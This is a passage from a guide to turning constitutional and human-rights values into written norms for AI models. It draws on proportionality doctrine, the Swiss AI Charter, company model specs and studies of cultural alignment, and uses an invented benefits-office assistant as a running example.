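The Labour government wants to stay in the Convention but have courts apply it more strictly in immigration cases. In a written answer of 6 November, UK Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), Lord Wood repeated the government's commitment and cited a declaration on how courts should treat migration, which the Convention's member states had agreed in May. The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November, changes how judges apply Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. The bill typically restricts "family life" to close relatives who live together, according to the Home Office's *Migrants exploiting human rights laws targeted in fresh reforms* (2026).

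In *Requalifying Article 8*, Rowe (2026) describes an earlier attempt to steer the judges. An act of 2014 required courts to "have regard" to a list of considerations, such as giving little weight to a private life that someone had built while in Britain unlawfully. The Supreme Court held that this wording left judges enough flexibility to avoid any decision that breached the Convention. The act also set out circumstances in which deportation was not in the public interest. Courts treated some of these as guarantees against deportation, which helped offenders who would have lost under the Convention alone. Rowe expects the new bill to remove those guarantees but not to require judges to decide Article 8 cases differently.

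A larger change is possible too. In August the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told journalists that his plans for devolution strengthened the argument for a written constitution, as Torrance (2026) reports in *Why does the UK not have a "written" constitution?*

Australians are debating whether to adopt a national charter. A parliamentary committee has recommended a human rights act, and Andrew Wilkie, a Hobart MP, has introduced a bill for one. According to SBS News' *Australia is the only major democracy without a human rights act* (2026), Labor could pass such a law with the Greens, over the Coalition's opposition. But the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, has been "carefully considering" the matter for two years. Taylor's *'Time for the government to act'* (2026) reports that in August campaigners presented a petition with more than 50,000 signatures. New South Wales may move first.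 Taylor's *Human Rights Act inquiry begins in NSW* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee there held hearings on a state bill in early November, after receiving 268 submissions.

In both countries, a right's legal status could change within a few years even if nobody's values change. A drafter should therefore keep the evidence for each value separate from the statute that currently protects it. In Britain, for example, the Supreme Court based its ruling on tribunal fees mainly on the common law, so access to the courts would still be protected if the Human Rights Act were repealed.

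### Proportionality, step by step

Almost every right in these charters has limits. A witness cannot lie to a jury and call it free speech. Section 1 of Canada's Charter permits only limits that are "prescribed by law" and "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", and New Zealand copied the phrases into section 5 of its own act. In *Oakes*, Chief Justice Brian Dickson turned this language into a test, now known as proportionality. Once someone shows that a law limits a right, the government has to prove four things:

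1. **Aim.** The purpose is important enough to justify limiting a right. Dickson's phrase was "pressing and substantial".
2. **Rational connection.** The measure actually serves that purpose.
3. **Minimal impairment.** It limits the right as little as possible.
4. **Overall balance.** The good it does is in proportion to the harm.

The law in *Oakes* passed the first step, because stopping drug dealing was clearly important. It failed the second, because someone with a few grams of a drug may well have bought it for himself, and it was irrational to infer from possession alone that he was a dealer. The court therefore did not need to consider the third step. It relaxed that step in later cases, because a judge can nearly always imagine a slightly milder law. It now accepts a measure within a reasonable range of alternatives.

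The same steps apply to the notice in the invented benefits office. The example assumes that discouraging an appeal limits the right to one, although no court has decided this. In Canada the notice might fail before the first step, because section 1 covers only limits prescribed by law and no law mentions such notices. The example therefore also assumes that a regulation authorises them.

If the office only wants fewer appeals, it is limiting the right for its own sake. Better aims would be clearing a backlog so that other appellants wait less, or sparing people a hopeless case. The notice would probably reduce the backlog. It is less clear that it would spare people hopeless cases, because a claimant who reads that appeals rarely succeed learns nothing about her own. Assuming that her appeal is hopeless because most appeals fail would repeat the flaw of the law in *Oakes*, which drew a conclusion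 about one person from a generalisation about many.

Some invented figures show what the office would need to know. Say it refuses 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 people appeal and 200 of them win. After the notice goes out, only 1,000 appeal. If *s* is the share of those who win, the number of people who would have won but no longer appeal is

200 − 1,000*s*

If the success rate stays at 10 per cent, 100 people a year miss out on money they were entitled to. If it rises to 20 per cent, the notice has deterred only people who would have lost. The office could find out which is happening by sending the notice to a random half of claimants for a few months, though it would be experimenting on people who need the money.

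The notice is weakest at the third step. A letter that also explained how to appeal would still warn people about the cost, and would help those with good cases to recognise them. The office has no good reason to send the shorter letter unless it can show that the fuller one would barely reduce the backlog. If it can show this, the fourth step still requires a moral judgement about how many people may wrongly lose an income so that others wait a few weeks less.

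### Who should decide the limits

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks elected legislators should make that judgement. *The Core of the Case against Judicial Review* (2006) describes a society with a working democracy and courts and a general commitment to rights, whose members still disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Someone has to settle the disagreement, and supreme court judges do it by majority vote, just as legislators do. Waldron asks why the votes of a few judges should count for more than everyone else's. A citizen whose side loses in the legislature at least had an equal say in choosing its members.

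Waldron also doubts that judges reason better about rights than legislators. When the House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, members argued directly about the fetus and the women risking dangerous operations. In *Roe v Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court spent most of its opinion on precedent, history and the text of the constitution, and only a few paragraphs on the moral question. Waldron objects to courts having the power to refuse to apply a statute, but much less to courts that can only declare it incompatible with rights.

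Defenders of entrenched rights reply that a majority cannot fairly judge the limits of its own power, any more than a litigant can judge his own case. Waldron answers that the same is true of any final authority, including a supreme court that rules on its own powers. In his view, a vote becomes tyrannical when the winners wrongly deny rights to the losers. But he distinguishes the people who win a vote from the people whose interests are at stake, and on many questions the two groups overlap a good deal. Women and men voted on both sides of the abortion debate, for example.

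That answer is much weaker when the people affected have few votes or none. Prisoners cannot vote on whether prisoners should vote. Benefit claimants can vote, but most voters have never had a claim refused. Waldron accepts that his argument may not hold for minorities whom the majority despises, and the public discussions of 2010 suggest that some Britons would put benefit claimants in that group. His argument also doesn't support letting an AI company decide the limits itself, because the company is neither independent like a court nor elected like a parliament.

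Common lawyers also object to charters because they think writing down some rights weakens the others. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a bill of rights would be dangerous because officials could claim power over anything it left out. The Americans responded with the Ninth Amendment, which states that people keep rights the Constitution does not list. Similarly, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Guide for Policy and Legal Advisors* warns officials not to assume that a right does not exist just because the Bill of Rights Act omits it.

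Such clauses cannot stop lawyers from reading the list first. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), three British prisoners wanted hearings where they could speak to the board in person. Their lawyers relied almost entirely on the Convention. The Supreme Court ruled in the prisoners' favour, but Lord Reed began with the common law's own standards of fairness and explained that the Human Rights Act had not replaced them. A year later, in another case, Lord Toulson complained that the Act was never meant to turn the common law into an "ossuary". The common lawyers had been right that lawyers would turn to the list first, but judges could still apply the common law rights.

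A model may learn more easily than a lawyer to discount values that a charter doesn't list. Like the models that Jin and colleagues trained on detailed rules, it may follow the wording too closely. After training on ten named values, for example, it might treat an eleventh as unimportant. Stating that the list is incomplete would help only if the training examples included values that are not on it.

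### Whether written rights change behaviour

All of these arguments assume that writing a right down makes some difference. The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested this in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). They recorded which of six political rights appeared in the constitutions of 186 countries and compared the texts with ratings of how governments behaved. They used several statistical methods to test whether governments whose constitutions contained a right respected it more than otherwise similar governments whose constitutions did not.

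The rights to form trade unions and political parties were associated with better treatment, but rights that people exercise alone, such as free expression, were not. In their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Chilton and Versteeg added religious freedom to the rights that seem to work, and found no clear effect from bans on torture or from rights to education and health care. Their explanation is that unions, parties and churches have members, money and a reason to defend the right they depend on, whereas torture victims seldom know one another. Even well-organised groups can lose to a determined government, so Chilton and Versteeg compare these groups' rights to speed bumps, which can slow a government down but not stop it.

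Two Canadian strikes show both halves of the finding. In November 2022 Ontario used section 33 to ban a strike by about 55,000 school workers. Other unions threatened to join them, and the legislature repealed the ban within two weeks. In October 2025 Alberta used section 33 to end a strike by about 51,000 teachers. Union leaders again talked of a general strike, but the teachers went back to work.

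The statistics cannot show that the written rights caused the better treatment. Countries choose which rights to write down, and one with strong unions is likely both to protect them in its constitution and to respect them in practice. A country may also ban torture because its last government practised it, which could make bans look less effective than they are. In a separate 2015 study of torture bans, Chilton and Versteeg tried to correct for this by using each country's other constitutional commitments to find fair comparisons, and they still found no reduction in torture. Researchers also rely on coarse ratings of government conduct, which can miss small improvements. The studies compare constitutions that contain a right with those that do not, so they provide little evidence on whether a country does better with Canada's strong form or New Zealand's weak one.

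The findings are discouraging for the right to challenge an official decision. Claimants appeal one at a time and usually have no organisation behind them. The tribunal fees case succeeded because a trade union brought it, with money and lawyers that no underpaid worker had. A developer, however, can train a model on a written norm directly, without waiting for somebody to sue. Someone still has to notice when the model ignores the norm, and advice charities that see hundreds of official letters are better placed to do so than a claimant who sees one.

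### From charters to model norms

Each charter suggests a kind of norm that a drafter could give a model. The last column of the table applies that norm to the invented benefits office.

| Legal arrangement | Kind of model norm | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian courts strike a law down | A fixed limit that no instruction can lift | Refuse to tell claimants that they cannot appeal when they can |
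| British courts reinterpret a law under section 3 | A strong presumption when interpreting instructions | Treat a request to stress the costs as leaving room to explain how to appeal |
| Victorian courts make a declaration and a minister responds | A flagged conflict passed to a person | Report to a named manager that the official wants the explanation left out |
| New Zealand courts apply a clear statute despite the right | A default that users can change | Include the explanation unless the official clearly asks to omit it |

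A specification can combine these norms, as the statutes do. British judges try to reinterpret a law before they declare it incompatible, and an assistant could likewise look for a harmless reading of its instructions before it reports a conflict.

The most serious limit of this analogy is that no parliament has to respond to a model. After a court makes a declaration, ministers have to defend their response in public, and voters can remove them. An assistant's warning may reach only the official who wanted the discouraging notice. A default that users can change has the same problem. New Zealanders elect the Parliament that can override their rights, but claimants don't choose the official, and they may never find out that he changed a setting.

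A court also hears both sides before it rules, while the assistant hears only from the official. If the assistant misjudges a conflict, it could repeat the mistake in thousands of letters before anyone appeals. A fixed limit is also less binding in a specification than in a constitution, because training makes the assistant likely to follow the limit but doesn't guarantee that it will.

An official whose assistant refuses to write a letter can still write it himself, so in this respect the model's norms are less binding than a court's power to strike down a law. A drafter in a country where Parliament has the last word can therefore include a few fixed limits without giving the model a judge's power. This would no longer be true if the office came to depend on the assistant for all its letters. Even now, Waldron's argument is a reason to restrict such limits to matters on which hardly anyone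 disagrees, such as lying to claimants about their right to appeal.

The discouraging notice is a harder case because it is truthful and people disagree about it. A strong presumption in favour of explaining how to appeal fits the evidence better than a fixed limit. If the official insists on leaving the explanation out, the assistant should refer the conflict to someone outside his team who must reply by a set date, as Victoria's ministers must. If the office has no such person, the drafter should make the presumption harder to override, because otherwise claimants would get the notice the official first asked for.

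## Drafting the model's text

The drafter now has to turn her file of evidence, and her view of how binding each value should be, into sentences that a developer can use to train a model. The training method affects which sentences will work. In the method that Bai and colleagues introduced, the judging model receives one randomly chosen principle at a time, so each principle has to make sense alone. A Swiss team that wrote a charter in 2025 gave its judging model the whole text instead. Clauses can then refer to one another, but the model has to identify which ones are relevant to the answer it is judging.

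For each value, the drafter needs a sentence about what the model should do, a statement of how easily an instruction can override the value, the reasons people give for it, and some decided cases. In Britain, she could find all of these for the value of access to an appeal. She then has to decide how much of this to give the model.

### Reasons and worked cases

Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices, for example in what they wrote about literal instructions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". They list what it should consider, such as the person's underlying goals, unstated standards, right to make their own decisions and long-term wellbeing, and let Claude judge how to balance them.

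OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning about a model that "follows instructions only literally" and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. In the example that follows, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made.

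The companies want much the same behaviour here and differ mainly in how they describe it. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes Anthropic's method as discussing with Claude the rationale for its values. OpenAI gives each principle a level of authority that determines who can override it, and illustrates many principles with sample requests. The version of these principles that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, now superseded, showed good and bad replies side by side.

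Anthropic thinks a model with good judgment will cope better with unforeseen situations than one that follows rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to check, and it keeps a few for the gravest dangers. But it worries that a rigid rule can also teach a model something unintended. If trainers made Claude recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

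OpenAI worries more about a model that acts on its own view of the good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what benefits society would mean the company was "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers a chain of command that ranks the Spec above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

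The October revision relies somewhat more on the model's judgment. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the old and new versions, thinks the difference from Anthropic's approach has, if anything, grown, because OpenAI still writes rules of action while Anthropic describes a character.

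A text that explains its reasons helps a model with cases that no one has decided yet. But it relies on judgment that the model acquired in pretraining, mostly from text written in other societies. A model told to use good judgment about a Māori custom may therefore only be guessing.

Worked cases suit a society whose values are found mostly in examples, because a drafter can take them from the record with all their details, including ones whose importance nobody has yet put into words. How useful the cases are depends on whether the drafter chooses hard ones. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that everything in them favours the same reply. In Horty's reason model, a case with no reasons on the losing side doesn't rank any reason above another, so it gives no guidance on later conflicts between reasons.

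A British judgment combines the two styles, since it gives the facts, the result and the judge's reasons. It is probably the best pattern for a drafter in a common-law country, although a specification has room for only a few lines on what a judge would cover in fifty pages.

One of OpenAI's additions to the new Spec is a default of following relevant social norms, which a model can do only if it knows them. This matters especially for countries that have never written down their fundamental values.

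### The Swiss AI Charter

The clearest example of a team writing a model's text for one country comes from Switzerland. In September 2025, two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of language models with public weights, training data and code. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, explain that ordinary preference data doesn't reflect the values of a particular population. They therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter to guide answers on moral, political, social and cultural questions.

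The charter draws on what are described as Switzerland's constitutional values: neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. It also draws on the country's traditions of direct democracy, privacy protection and collective decision-making. Switzerland has a codified constitution, but some of these values are upheld largely through practice. For example, the main parties have shared the seats in the federal government for decades, though no law requires them to.

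The charter is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles, divided into 68 numbered clauses. The table gives part of what each article requires, along with survey results.

| Article | Part of what it requires | "Always/definitely yes" (%) | Agreement without neutral answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Put factual correctness above style | 75.2 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | Separate facts from opinion, and admit when the answer is unknown | 87.1 | 99.4 |
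| 3. Respectful communication | Avoid taking sides too soon | 70.3 | 95.4 |
| 4. Preventing harm | Refuse requests that involve violence or illegal activity | 91.3 | 98.9 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | Choose the least invasive option that achieves the aim | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional competence | Give legal or medical background, not advice on a specific case | 61.8 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | Build consensus, and prefer local solutions and careful steps | 61.0 | 94.9 |
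| 8. Autonomy and boundaries | Support independent judgment and collect little personal data | 72.6 | 96.4 |
| 9. Long-term orientation | Consider effects on later generations | 59.5 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human agency | Leave final decisions to people | 70.2 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | Be open about being an AI, and claim no emotions | 66.1 | 95.8 |

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through the online platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH, and used the answers of the roughly 88 per cent who passed an attention check. Respondents read the full text of each article, in random order, and chose one of five answers about how far chatbots should follow it. Among non-neutral answers, agreement with the articles ranged from 92.6 to 99.4 per cent.

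Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives average agreement as 97.3 per cent, but the 11 printed rates average 96.4. The smallest share of answers it reports, 0.5 per cent, would be less than one person out of 163. These slips don't change the result much, since rates recalculated from the printed answers are above 93 per cent for every article.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues are confident, based on the survey, that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". The survey is good evidence that these respondents found the charter acceptable, but weaker evidence that the values are Swiss, because nobody asked people in France or Japan, who might have agreed just as readily. Respondents most strongly supported articles that would suit any country, such as preventing harm. Collective decision-making, the article closest to Swiss politics, had the second-lowest share of respondents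 who thought chatbots should definitely follow it. It also came near the bottom when respondents ranked the articles by importance, while knowledge and reasoning came top.

Respondents also had to accept or reject each article as a whole. Article 7 has eight clauses, so someone who likes consensus but thinks climate policy needs abrupt change had to give a single answer covering both views. Unlike the Americans who used Polis, the Swiss respondents couldn't propose anything of their own, though the team plans to open the charter to wider participation.

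### From the charter to a score

The team used a language model to pick out questions whose answers would depend on a person's ideology, and applied the charter only to those. For other questions, the team scored answers with an existing reward model trained on 26 million comparisons.

For each controversial question, the team collected answers from several models. Some of the models played invented characters, one of which was based on the charter. The team added ten answers from Apertus itself. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged each answer separately. It was given the full charter, the question and the answer, and instructed to reply with only a rating from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

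Instead of using the single number the judge chose, the team averaged all nine, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the judge gave probabilities of 20 per cent to a 6, 50 per cent to a 7 and 30 per cent to an 8, the score would be 7.1. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs, because this method had been slightly more accurate in a test. Finally, the team trained Apertus to favour high-ranking answers over its own earlier ones.

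In that test, the team had Qwen3-32B spoil a good answer step by step, for example by adding false facts, bad logic or spelling mistakes, and checked whether the judge's ratings put the versions in the right order. This shows that the judge could recognise a worse answer, but the team needed it to tell which of two well-written answers about immigration was more faithful to Swiss values, and the test didn't cover that.

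### Why agreement on principles doesn't settle conflicts

Suppose ten people all endorse Article 4, on preventing harm, and Article 8, on avoiding paternalism. A user then asks a chatbot how to go two weeks without food. Five of the ten want it to explain how to reduce the danger, and five want it to refuse. A survey that asked about each article separately would show unanimous support for both, just as it would if all ten wanted a refusal. The survey measures whether people give a principle some weight, but which response they want when two principles conflict depends on how much weight they give each one in that situation.

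Ranking the articles helps only a little. People may generally rank accuracy above preventing harm, because most questions are harmless, and still put safety first when someone is suicidal. An average rank also hides disagreement, since an article that half the respondents put first and half put last ends up in the middle.

Article 5 sets out the charter's method for resolving conflicts. The AI should avoid established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, be wary of irreversible actions, choose the least invasive option and preserve as much of the losing principle as possible. This is close to the proportionality test in *Oakes*, which also puts the questions in a sensible order but still requires someone to answer them. Other clauses make conflicts harder to resolve. Under Article 1, accuracy, completeness and usefulness "must always take priority", and under Article 4, human safety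 "must always take priority" over abstract considerations.

Article 5 also requires the AI to explain its compromises, but the judge gave only numbers, so nobody can see how it weighed one article against another. The team could have learned more by asking residents to choose between pairs of answers to questions where two articles conflict. Their choices would have shown what the public wanted in those cases and whether the judge's numbers matched.

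### A cheaper route

Apertus needed up to 4,096 processors because the team trained it from scratch. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) shows that an institution can instead retrain an open model. Thomson Reuters, a news and information company, worked with Imperial College London and started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, though the whole project cost about $40 million.

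Chen and colleagues present Thomson as an example of "sovereign AI", which they define as an organisation's ability to build, deploy and govern AI independently. They align models with "custom constitutions" that express an institution's values, so Thomson doesn't provide a second national specification alongside Switzerland's. But a government could use the same approach.

Retraining a model to change its values is likely to have side effects. Snowdon, an intermediate model made by retraining Qwen mainly for this purpose, scored 85.3 per cent for political neutrality, up from 51.5. But its score on adversarial tests, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, fell from 95.9 to 78.8 per cent. The finished model, Thomson, scored 97.3 per cent for neutrality and 93.4 per cent on the adversarial tests.

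### Measuring how differently readers apply a rule

Even a carefully chosen principle has interpretive ambiguity, the room a written rule leaves for reasonable readers to apply it differently. He and colleagues, whose comparison of five models on 56 rules found frequent disagreement, also tried to reduce it. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of readers think an answer complies with a rule and the rest think it doesn't, the entropy in bits is

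H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is zero when all ten readers agree and 1 bit, the maximum for two choices, when they split 5–5. A 9–1 split gives 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits, so a single dissenter produces almost half the maximum.

He and colleagues ran all their tests on the same 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. In one experiment, they left the rules unchanged and told a panel of five open models, including Qwen3-32B, the Swiss judge, how to interpret them. They chose the five rules that the panel had disagreed on most in a trial and tried 12 instructions, adapted from principles that American judges use to read statutes. One instruction was to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose.

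For all five rules, disagreement was highest or close to highest when the models had no instructions. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit. Without instructions, the models mostly read rules broadly, though most of them gave a narrow reading to a general rule about being ethical.

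A drafter for Britain could instruct the model to follow the principle of legality, as British judges already do. The model would then read an official's general request for a "short, firm letter" as leaving the claimant's rights in place, unless the official clearly asked for something else.

In the other experiment, the researchers rewrote the rules. Here the readers were all the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, given each of the 12 instructions in turn. In each of up to ten rounds, a smaller model proposed ten new wordings of a rule, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement among the readers on a set of difficult conversations. They also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original wording. The table shows the best revisions of the five rules they studied.

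| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before (bits) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
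| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 per cent on conversations that the researchers had not used to write the revisions. They also asked seven people to compare the wordings, and most of them thought these revisions did not substantially change the meaning.

Their view of the first three rules is hard to accept. A duty to oppose torture became a duty not to promote it, and two duties to respect rights became duties not to violate them. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether a recipe "discourages" it, but they will all accept that a recipe doesn't promote it. Some of the new agreement therefore probably comes from rules that demand less. They acknowledge that their method makes readers more consistent but doesn't guarantee that the rule still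 means what its writers intended.

The same thing could happen to a right of appeal. Readers might disagree about whether a letter "helps people to appeal" but agree that it "doesn't prevent them from appealing", and a notice that discourages appeals would easily pass the second test. Readers also sometimes disagree because the society does, and the drafter should then mark the provision as contested instead of refining its wording.

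### Three drafts for the benefits office

For the invented benefits office, the drafter writes three versions of a norm to cover notices like the one the official wants. The shortest is a rule:

> Every letter refusing a claim must give the deadline for appealing, the steps to take and a source of free advice.

Anyone can check whether a letter complies with the rule, but the assistant could comply and still put the steps in small print after a page of warnings. It might also decide that the rule doesn't cover a text message, or a letter that reduces a benefit without refusing a claim.

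A principle with reasons covers more:

> Help officials write letters that leave people free to decide whether to appeal. Officials make mistakes, people who lose an income deserve a hearing, and an office should not discourage challenges to its own decisions.

This applies to text messages and small print, but the assistant has to judge what leaves people free to decide. It might conclude that claimants need to know the success rate and put it in the first line. It might also go too far the other way and write letters urging everyone to appeal, which would mislead people with hopeless cases.

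The last version replaces the reasons with cases:

> Letters should not steer people away from appeals they might win. They should include the steps for appealing, even if an official wants to omit them to save space. If an official wants to mention that appeals take nine months, the letter should say so beside the steps. If an official wants to repeat that most appeals fail, the letter should say so only once, also beside the steps.

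The assistant now has guidance about emphasis, but it might miss a tactic that is unlike any of the cases, such as assuring claimants that two experts have already checked the decision. It might also copy an incidental detail from a case, such as mentioning a nine-month wait in an office where appeals take three months.

Before giving any version to a developer, the drafter can test how people read it. Suppose she shows ten colleagues a letter with a page of warnings followed by the deadline, the steps and an advice line in small print, and asks whether each draft allows it. These results are invented too:

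| Draft | Allowed | Not allowed | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Principle with reasons | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Principle with cases | 1 | 9 | 0.47 |

The rule makes everyone agree on the answer she was trying to avoid. She would do better to keep it for the deadline, the steps and the advice line, where nobody gains from ambiguity, and to use the principle, with its reasons and cases, to decide what to emphasize. She could then add the small-print letter as the next case.

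## Testing the model and revising its norms

After training an assistant on the drafter's text, a developer has to test how the assistant behaves. A good place to start is its jurisdictional default, the country whose rules it applies when the user has not named one. A carefully drafted norm about appeals will not help a British claimant if the assistant describes American procedure.

### Whose rules the model assumes

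For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Social assistance for low-income households", and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to seven models, four American and three Chinese. Each model answered with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual reader labelled all 2,520 answers according to whose rules they used. A second reader relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83 per cent.

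The table combines the results for all seven models. It leaves out the instruction to be helpful, which made little difference to how often the models chose a single country.

| Rules the answer used (%) | English, no instruction | English, one answer only | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 23.6 | 74.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Chinese | 3.6 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
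| Another country or region | 1.2 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Several countries | 46.2 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| None in particular | 25.5 | 8.3 | 35.5 | 42.9 |

When prompted in English, the models often compared several countries if they were free to, but mostly chose the United States when they had to give a single answer. The language of the prompt mattered more than where the model came from. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used American rules more often than the American models did (81 per cent against 70).

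This is a bad sign for Britain, New Zealand and Australia, which share a language with the United States. Americans refused a disability benefit generally have 60 days to ask for reconsideration, while British claimants usually have a month. A Briton who relied on the American answer could therefore lose the right to challenge the decision. An American answer about free expression could also mislead a New Zealander by suggesting that a court might strike down a statute.

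But the results don't show that lacking a bill of rights makes the problem worse. Wang and Suresh did not compare countries with and without one, and English-speaking Canadians, who have a charter, may well get American answers too. The published figures don't break down by country the 16 per cent of answers that used another country's rules, so some may have used British rules. The prompts also gave less context than most real questions do. The labels record which country's law an answer describes, but its advice may reflect another country's values.

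An office can tell its assistant which country it is in, although the experiment did not test how well that works. Claimants who take their refusal letter to a general chatbot at home do not have this protection. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask where the user is, or state at the start which country an answer covers.

### Whether national models know their own society

A government could try to avoid the defaults of foreign models by commissioning its own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, and includes cultural fit as one factor governments should consider. Two studies from 2025 suggest that using a domestic developer doesn't guarantee cultural fit.

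The Chinese government requires the country's models to embed socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys of moral attitudes with those of thousands of people in both countries. It measured similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers have the same pattern of high and low ratings and 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

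All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions from the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher on average, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. Haslett and colleagues suspect the causes include the amount of English in the training data, the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, and American ideas of what counts as harmless.

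On one question that matters for a benefits office, the models and the Americans thought it less justifiable to take government benefits illicitly than the Chinese participants did. A model with stricter views than the local public might treat claimants with more suspicion, though nobody tested that here.

The study is weaker evidence about the government's directive than it first appears. The researchers left out questions about politics and security because they had no Chinese answers to compare, and official values may have changed the models most on those subjects. Chinese people also disagreed among themselves. On one of the surveys, their average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to other Chinese people's, though the models leaned towards Americans much more strongly.

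*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of ten models on multiple-choice questions about six countries. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table shows accuracy for the five countries other than the United States. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B are both American.

| Country | Home-grown model | Its score (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Llama3-8B (%) |
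|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B (from Sweden) | 61.4 | 95.0 | 62.4 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its own country. The Thai and Nordic models are much smaller than GPT-4o, so a fairer comparison is with Llama 3, which their developers started from. Both scored about a point below Llama3-8B, so the extra training on local text did not help them on this test. South Korea's HyperClovaX did much better, beating the large French and Chinese models by at least 14 points on Korean questions. Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate longer answers. For fit with Norwegian society, GPT-4o scored 5.0 out of 5 and the Nordic model scored 1.8.

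These models date from about 2024, and newer results are more favourable to local training. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), models from a region gained more from answering in the region's language than other models did. Four recent American models, including GPT-5.4, also answered most questions about a culture better in its own language than in English. A drafter should therefore test a model in every language her public uses. For example, on the Sri Lankan values test by Muthugala and colleagues, one foreign model was right 71 per cent of the time in English and 29 per cent in Sinhala.

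Most of these tests measure knowledge of a society, which is easier to learn than the society's values. One of the Korean questions, for example, asks which festival was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. A model could answer all such questions correctly and still write a letter that local people would think unfair. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that questions about famous history and culture can't distinguish between models, because the answers are all over the web.

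### A test plan for the benefits office

To test whether the assistant at the invented benefits office writes letters that the public would accept, the drafter should write new requests after training ends and keep them from the developer. She can't reuse the letter with the appeal steps in small print, because she has already turned it into a training case. It would be better to ask for a text message, a telephone script, or a letter assuring claimants that two experts have checked the decision. Some requests should be harmless, such as one for a shorter letter that keeps the deadline, to check whether the assistant has learned to lecture officials or urge everyone to appeal.

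She should run each request several times and vary the details that shouldn't matter. *GYROval* (2026) found that models' scores on cultural values moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale when details such as the model's role, the topic or the language changed, although the rank order stayed the same. She can therefore conclude little from a single score, but she can learn something by comparing two versions of the assistant under identical conditions.

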